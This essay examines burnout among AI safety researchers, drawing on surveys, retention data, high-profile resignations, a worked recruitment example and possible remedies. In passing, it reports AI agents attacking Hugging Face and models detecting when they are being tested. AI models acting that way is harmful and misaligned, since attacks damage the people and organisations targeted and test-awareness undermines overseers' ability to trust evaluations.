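A safety researcher who relapses after a month off has not necessarily lost hope, because rest doesn't cure ordinary burnout for long. Westman and Eden (1997), in *Effects of a Respite From Work on Burnout*, questioned 76 clerical workers before, during and after a holiday. Their burnout fell while they were away, but within three weeks of returning to the same jobs it was as bad as before. The researcher may have returned to a project she thinks is hopeless, or to a bad manager.

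### Despair, working conditions and high stakes

In one LessWrong commenter's experience, people burn out because they face a lot of pressure with little power, management or resources, or because they relied on a promise of support and community that turned out to be empty.

Research on other occupations helps separate the two explanations. For *The Job Demands-Resources Model of Burnout* (2001), Demerouti, Bakker and colleagues surveyed 374 people in human services, industry and transport. They distinguished the demands of a job, such as time pressure, from its resources, such as feedback, control and a supportive supervisor. High demands were linked mainly to exhaustion, and a lack of resources mainly to detachment from the work. Evidence that one's work is helping is a kind of feedback, so a researcher who loses hope will probably become detached before she becomes exhausted.

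If despair is the main cause, burnout should be most common among people who think their work can't help, whoever employs them. It should ease when they find a more promising project, even under the same manager. If working conditions are the main cause, burnout should cluster in certain organisations and teams, and people should recover after moving to a better-run one, even if they are no more hopeful about AI. Anyone testing this would have to ask about exhaustion separately, because psychologists include a sense of ineffectiveness in the definition of burnout, so people who doubt their work will score higher for that reason alone.

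People may also burn out because they think their work matters too much to stop. In June 2026 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address major global problems, recorded a podcast about the strain of working on existential risk. Therapists who treat such people had told the host about an early high, when someone discovers a hugely important problem that few others take seriously, followed by a constant low-level state of emergency. Over the years this can turn into a cycle of frantic work and collapse. Resting feels wrong to someone in this cycle because they have plenty of hope that effort will make a difference. Yudkowsky gives a similar account of burning himself out when he thought humanity had an even chance.

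These explanations overlap. A commenter who agreed about working conditions had heard people justify not improving them because AI risk is an emergency. A participant in a 2026 residency at Constellation, a Bay Area office where people from many AI safety organisations work, found some senior people excellent in a crisis but unreliable at ordinary things like giving clear instructions and following up. Belief in doom could therefore cause burnout by making good management seem like a luxury, even if nobody despairs. A talk about a wonderful future wouldn't help a junior researcher whose manager gives unclear instructions.

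Hopeful recruiting can also backfire if it promises a supportive community that doesn't exist. The recruit would then be disappointed for reasons unrelated to AI, and more hope at the start would make the disappointment worse.

### What the surveys measured

Spencer Greenberg, a guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast, ran the most relevant survey with his team at the psychology website Clearer Thinking. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. They worked on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes, and most were between 25 and 45 with less than ten years in their field. Without a response rate, it is impossible to tell to what extent the survey attracted people who were struggling.

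| Difficulty | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

Few respondents seemed to have a clinical anxiety disorder or major depression, but 52% said psychological difficulties at least moderately reduced their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

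These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that most burnout comes from despair. Even if every respondent who reported hopelessness or depression also reported burnout, they would make up only 29 of every 59 people with burnout, or just under half. The calculation assumes that roughly the same people answered both parts, and "some experience with burnout" could mean an episode years ago. People may also have been hopeless about a project without calling themselves hopeless in general. But if despair were the usual cause, more people should have mentioned it.

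The survey can't settle the question because it excludes people who had already left the field. Those who despaired may have left quickly, while those who were exhausted stayed. The survey also combines AI safety with animal welfare, where people grieve over present suffering rather than fear that everyone will die.

Another way to test the effect of thinking about extinction is to compare AI safety with fields that don't require it. In a *Nature* survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving because of mental health concerns related to their work. That is slightly more than the 45% in Greenberg's survey, although he also counted people who had only thought of cutting back. A meta-analysis of PhD students found significant symptoms of depression in 24%. A forum commenter found these comparisons using an AI model, and the surveys asked different questions. Still, the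 comparisons don't suggest that work on existential risk is unusually miserable.

*How tech workers actually feel about AI in 2026* (Lenny's Newsletter, 2026) reports record burnout among technology workers, but the survey is in its second year, so the record means only that burnout was higher than in 2025. The finding still suggests that an AI safety worker who burned out in 2026 might also have burned out at an ordinary software company.

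Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) studied alignment researchers more directly in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. They work at AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research. They recruited about 125 researchers, nearly all through a post on LessWrong, and promised to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. The survey's response rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many researchers saw the invitation.

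Most respondents were still doing alignment research even though they did not think it was on track to solve the problem. Doubting that the field will succeed therefore doesn't make people leave at once, though the survey missed anyone who had already left. Respondents scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions such as worry and sadness. If anxious people are more likely to choose AI safety, some of the distress in the field predates their work in it.

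The researchers also misjudged each other. Most did not expect human-level AI within five years, but they thought that most of their colleagues did. Climate experts made a similar mistake about their colleagues' views. The answers date from early 2024, before two years of rapid progress, so the forecasts are probably out of date.

### How many people leave

No survey seems to have measured how many people leave AI safety for each reason. MATS, the research fellowship, reports that about 80% of its alumni are still in the field. This means at most about 20% have left, but it doesn't show why. MATS fellows are also probably more committed than most, since competition for places is very strong.

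Some of them may have left because they couldn't find a job. MATS followed 18 fellows from one cohort for five months after an extension of the programme. Six were doing independent research, four were doing PhDs, three had jobs at established organisations and three were unemployed. MATS attributed the unemployment partly to a shortage of positions. Much of the field also works on short contracts. In a dataset of 647 people who had completed fellowships, 21.5% had done more than one. Someone who is "still in AI safety" after three years may have spent that time repeatedly applying for six months of funding.

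Job insecurity can also look like despair about AI. A researcher who writes gloomy posts in the month her grant runs out may be worried about AI, her income, or both.

### The mood in 2025 and 2026

Several recent posts by people in the field describe its mood, but nobody has checked these observations by asking the same people the same questions every year.

*Consider chilling out in 2028*, from mid-2025, argues that the community around LessWrong has spent about two decades trying to frighten people into giving money, frightening others or doing alignment research. Alarm makes sense in a burning house, it says, because people have to get out within minutes, but it makes less sense in a house sinking slowly into quicksand, because nobody can stay alarmed for decades. It says that feeling that a problem is dire and that nothing one does affects it is "a formula for burnout".

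The writer asks for a shared positive vision and remembers having one in 2011, when people were excited about training a generation of unusually sane and competent people who would improve the world. The training workshops attracted impressive people rather than creating them, and the vision faded without being replaced. This supports the idea that a vision can draw people in, but it also shows that the vision can fade when a community can't deliver it.

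The post also tentatively suggests that some people's sense of doom expresses pain from early childhood. A forum post can't establish this about anybody, and even if it were true, it would have no bearing on how dangerous AI is.

The writer suggested that people reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 feels much like 2025. The first person to reply objected that most people they knew with short timelines expected the critical period between about 2032 and 2037, so being alive in 2028 would prove little. A calm 2028 could still be a good reason to ask whether people can keep working in a state of alarm, whatever it shows about the forecasts.

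By April 2026 some people were asking whether the field had already failed. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of posts, answers no, but its writer thinks it noteworthy that the question felt unavoidable. The writer and others nearby had become more pessimistic about the plans they had in 2024. The third part lists reasons for optimism:

- Most people who build AI don't want it to kill them.
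- The American public distrusts AI companies and would probably support slowing them down.
- Most government institutes and company teams that work on safety have survived.
- Simple methods for controlling AI models have kept working for longer than some people expected.

Three months later, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which makes the last reason less comforting. The other reasons don't depend on that one, and they give even a researcher who isn't optimistic grounds for hope.

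After the July attack, a LessWrong writer who wants more psychological help for safety workers reported that some people had begun saying "we are in the endgame". The writer stressed that this was still rare but expected it to spread, and worried that desperate people might do harmful things. The post also describes widespread stress and defeatism, and people who carry on as if nothing were happening. The writer had done no studies, and someone looking for distressed people to help will meet more of them than most.

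A commenter under *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* had the impression that people were much more pessimistic in 2023 than in 2024 or 2025, but said this could be completely wrong.

### Leaving a company is not leaving the field

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, and his announcement drew more than 100 million views within days. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested.

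Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of data. Because he was not a safety researcher, his departure took nobody away from AI safety. Many safety advocates would count it as a success for the warnings if fear of catastrophe stopped people from making AI more powerful.

He said he quit because of how companies behave and how hard AI is becoming to oversee. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and had not seen it compromise on safety, but he thought competition could push teams to skip steps. Models had also begun to detect when researchers were testing them, which made the results harder to trust.

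In the thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints in Turkish, Coxon says he is optimistic that companies can coordinate, and that warnings like the Hugging Face attack have made agreements between American companies more feasible. By his account, many of the people who stayed at Anthropic were more fatalistic than he was. He thinks they understand the danger but keep building because they assume nobody else will act responsibly.

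*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger and that the company did not yet have a plan. Since the two agreed about the danger, their beliefs about it can't explain why Coxon resigned and Hubinger stayed. They did different work, and they may disagree about whether someone can do more good inside the company or outside it.

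Fortune (2026) compares Coxon's resignation with earlier ones. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI, and became one of the best-known advocates of AI safety. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 because he thought it was neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". He joined Anthropic the same month to continue working on alignment, so his resignation should not be counted as a departure from AI safety.

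Mrinank Sharma, who had worked on safeguards at Anthropic, warned in his February 2026 resignation letter that the world was in peril. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, he wrote that he had wanted to say goodbye honestly before "a period of quiet". That phrase could mean a rest, a change of direction or something else, so it doesn't show whether he was exhausted or had lost hope.

The participant in the Constellation residency described a clearer case of exhaustion. Another resident arrived with good connections in AI safety and plans for a major life change to work in the field, but burned out quickly and moved back towards a more conventional career. Workload alone didn't seem to explain it. The resident already found it hard to separate work from private life, and in the Bay Area AI safety came up at lunch, at home and at parties. A different recruiting message would not have changed that social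 environment.

People can also step back because they have become less worried. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes a safety researcher who had concluded that alignment would probably be easy. When he said so, people asked whether he was more than 99% sure, and told him to keep working because of the remaining 1%. The writer objects that someone whose main problem has become a hundred times less important should be free to reconsider his career.

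A commenter pointed out that few experts share this researcher's confidence. But if he is sincere, he would be leaving out of optimism rather than despair, much like the people in the climate experiment who became less motivated after hearing good news. Stressing the remaining 1% chance that he is wrong might keep him in the field, but it wouldn't give him a good reason to stay.

### When a message that loses more people is better

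As an invented example, suppose message A brings 100 people into AI safety and message B brings in 60. Each year, 30% of A's remaining recruits leave, compared with 10% of B's. After t years, 100 × 0.7ᵗ of A's recruits and 60 × 0.9ᵗ of B's remain.

| Years since joining | Still working, A | Still working, B | Total years of work, A | Total years of work, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 54 | 84 | 57 |
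| 2 | 49 | 49 | 143 | 108 |
| 3 | 34 | 44 | 184 | 154 |
| 5 | 17 | 35 | 233 | 233 |
| 10 | 3 | 21 | 272 | 371 |

B has more people left than A from just after the second year. But A's recruits have done more work by then, and B needs about five years to catch up on the total, assuming that people leave steadily throughout each year. For someone who wants as much research as possible before superintelligence, A is the better choice if they expect it in three years, and B if they expect it in ten.

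An organiser who cares most about who is still in the field at the critical moment would switch to B sooner, since B has more people left after three years. B also does better if experienced researchers are worth more than beginners. A researcher in her fifth year can supervise newcomers and remember which ideas have already failed, and many organisations say they are short of such people.

The comparison assumes that everyone who joins finds a job. If there are only 60 positions, 40 of A's 100 recruits add little work in the first year, although some could later replace people who leave. The comparison also counts only research output. A message that loses 66 of its 100 recruits within three years may leave some of them with a gap in their careers and a lasting sense of failure, and whoever recruited them bears some responsibility for that.

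Nobody has measured how many people recruited by a frightening or a hopeful message later leave, so A is not necessarily the frightening message and B the hopeful one. Hopeful recruits might leave sooner if progress disappoints them, and frightened ones might stay because they can't bear to do nothing.

Changing the workplace could also matter more than changing the message. If better management cut A's yearly losses from 30% to 20%, A would have 51 people left after three years, compared with B's 44.

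### Remedies

**Defined projects.** Some people in Greenberg's survey said their anxiety fell once they started concrete work, according to Rodriguez (2026), who hosted the 80,000 Hours podcast. Fear-appeal research would predict this, since a project gives a frightened person something they can do. But people may also start projects when they already feel better. The Effective Altruism Forum writer who blames burnout on a lack of hope suggests choosing work that is enjoyable in itself, so that the time isn't wasted if the plan fails.

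That writer also recommends spending one to three minutes a day imagining one's plan succeeding. Oettingen's experiments suggest that it helps to imagine the main obstacle as well.

**Less news.** Greenberg compares researchers who follow every AI announcement to a friend of his who is terrified of flying. The friend flies often, but only after obsessively checking that the weather is perfect, so he comes to believe that flying is safe only if he checks. The comparison is imperfect because flying really is safe, but checking the news every hour doesn't make AI safer either. Greenberg reads one news story a day and advises people in AI to rely on a few trusted sources, since most updates only remind them of a danger they already know about.

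**Acceptance of grim odds.** Rodriguez reports Greenberg's view that people who accept the facts stop mentally fighting them and have more energy to act. Greenberg's example is a patient who accepts that she will probably die and does everything she can to improve her chances. Another Effective Altruism Forum writer describes being at peace while expecting doom and working against it, and compares this to enjoying a video game that nobody can win. He credits meditation but says he can't explain how to do it. A reader replied that, as a parent, he is more motivated by fury at the people who impose the risk. Both men are describing what works for themselves, and a programme that taught everyone to be calm might remove some people's motivation to work.

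**Peer support and counselling.** Rethink Wellbeing runs free groups in which people practise cognitive behavioural therapy together. Its operations lead says that earlier groups of effective altruists may have gained four to eight productive hours a week. That would be a large benefit, but the estimate comes from the organisation that runs the groups, and the participants chose to join.

Professional help is available, but people may not be using it. One directory for effective altruists lists 80 providers, yet a coach who had worked in that community for nearly five years had received only about a dozen enquiries outside conferences. Another coach says people who worry about AI often spend most of a therapy session explaining the subject to someone who doesn't know it. Both coaches would benefit if more people sought coaching, as the second acknowledges. A therapist who already knows what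 alignment is might save a client a few sessions, but nobody has compared the results of therapists with and without that knowledge.

There seem to be no controlled trials of these remedies among AI safety workers. The best evidence comes from doctors, who also do exhausting work with high stakes. *Controlled Interventions to Reduce Burnout in Physicians* (Panagioti, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2017) pooled 19 studies with 1,550 participants. Programmes aimed at individual doctors, such as mindfulness training, reduced burnout by 0.18 standard deviations, while changes to the organisation, such as better schedules and lighter workloads, reduced it by 0.45.

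Doctors can usually see whether a patient recovers, so doubts about whether their work helps may contribute less to their burnout than to that of AI safety researchers. Even so, an AI safety organisation that is losing people could start by giving junior staff clear goals, regular feedback and longer contracts. These changes don't require anyone to become more optimistic about AI, and researchers who think humanity will probably die need good management as much as everyone else.
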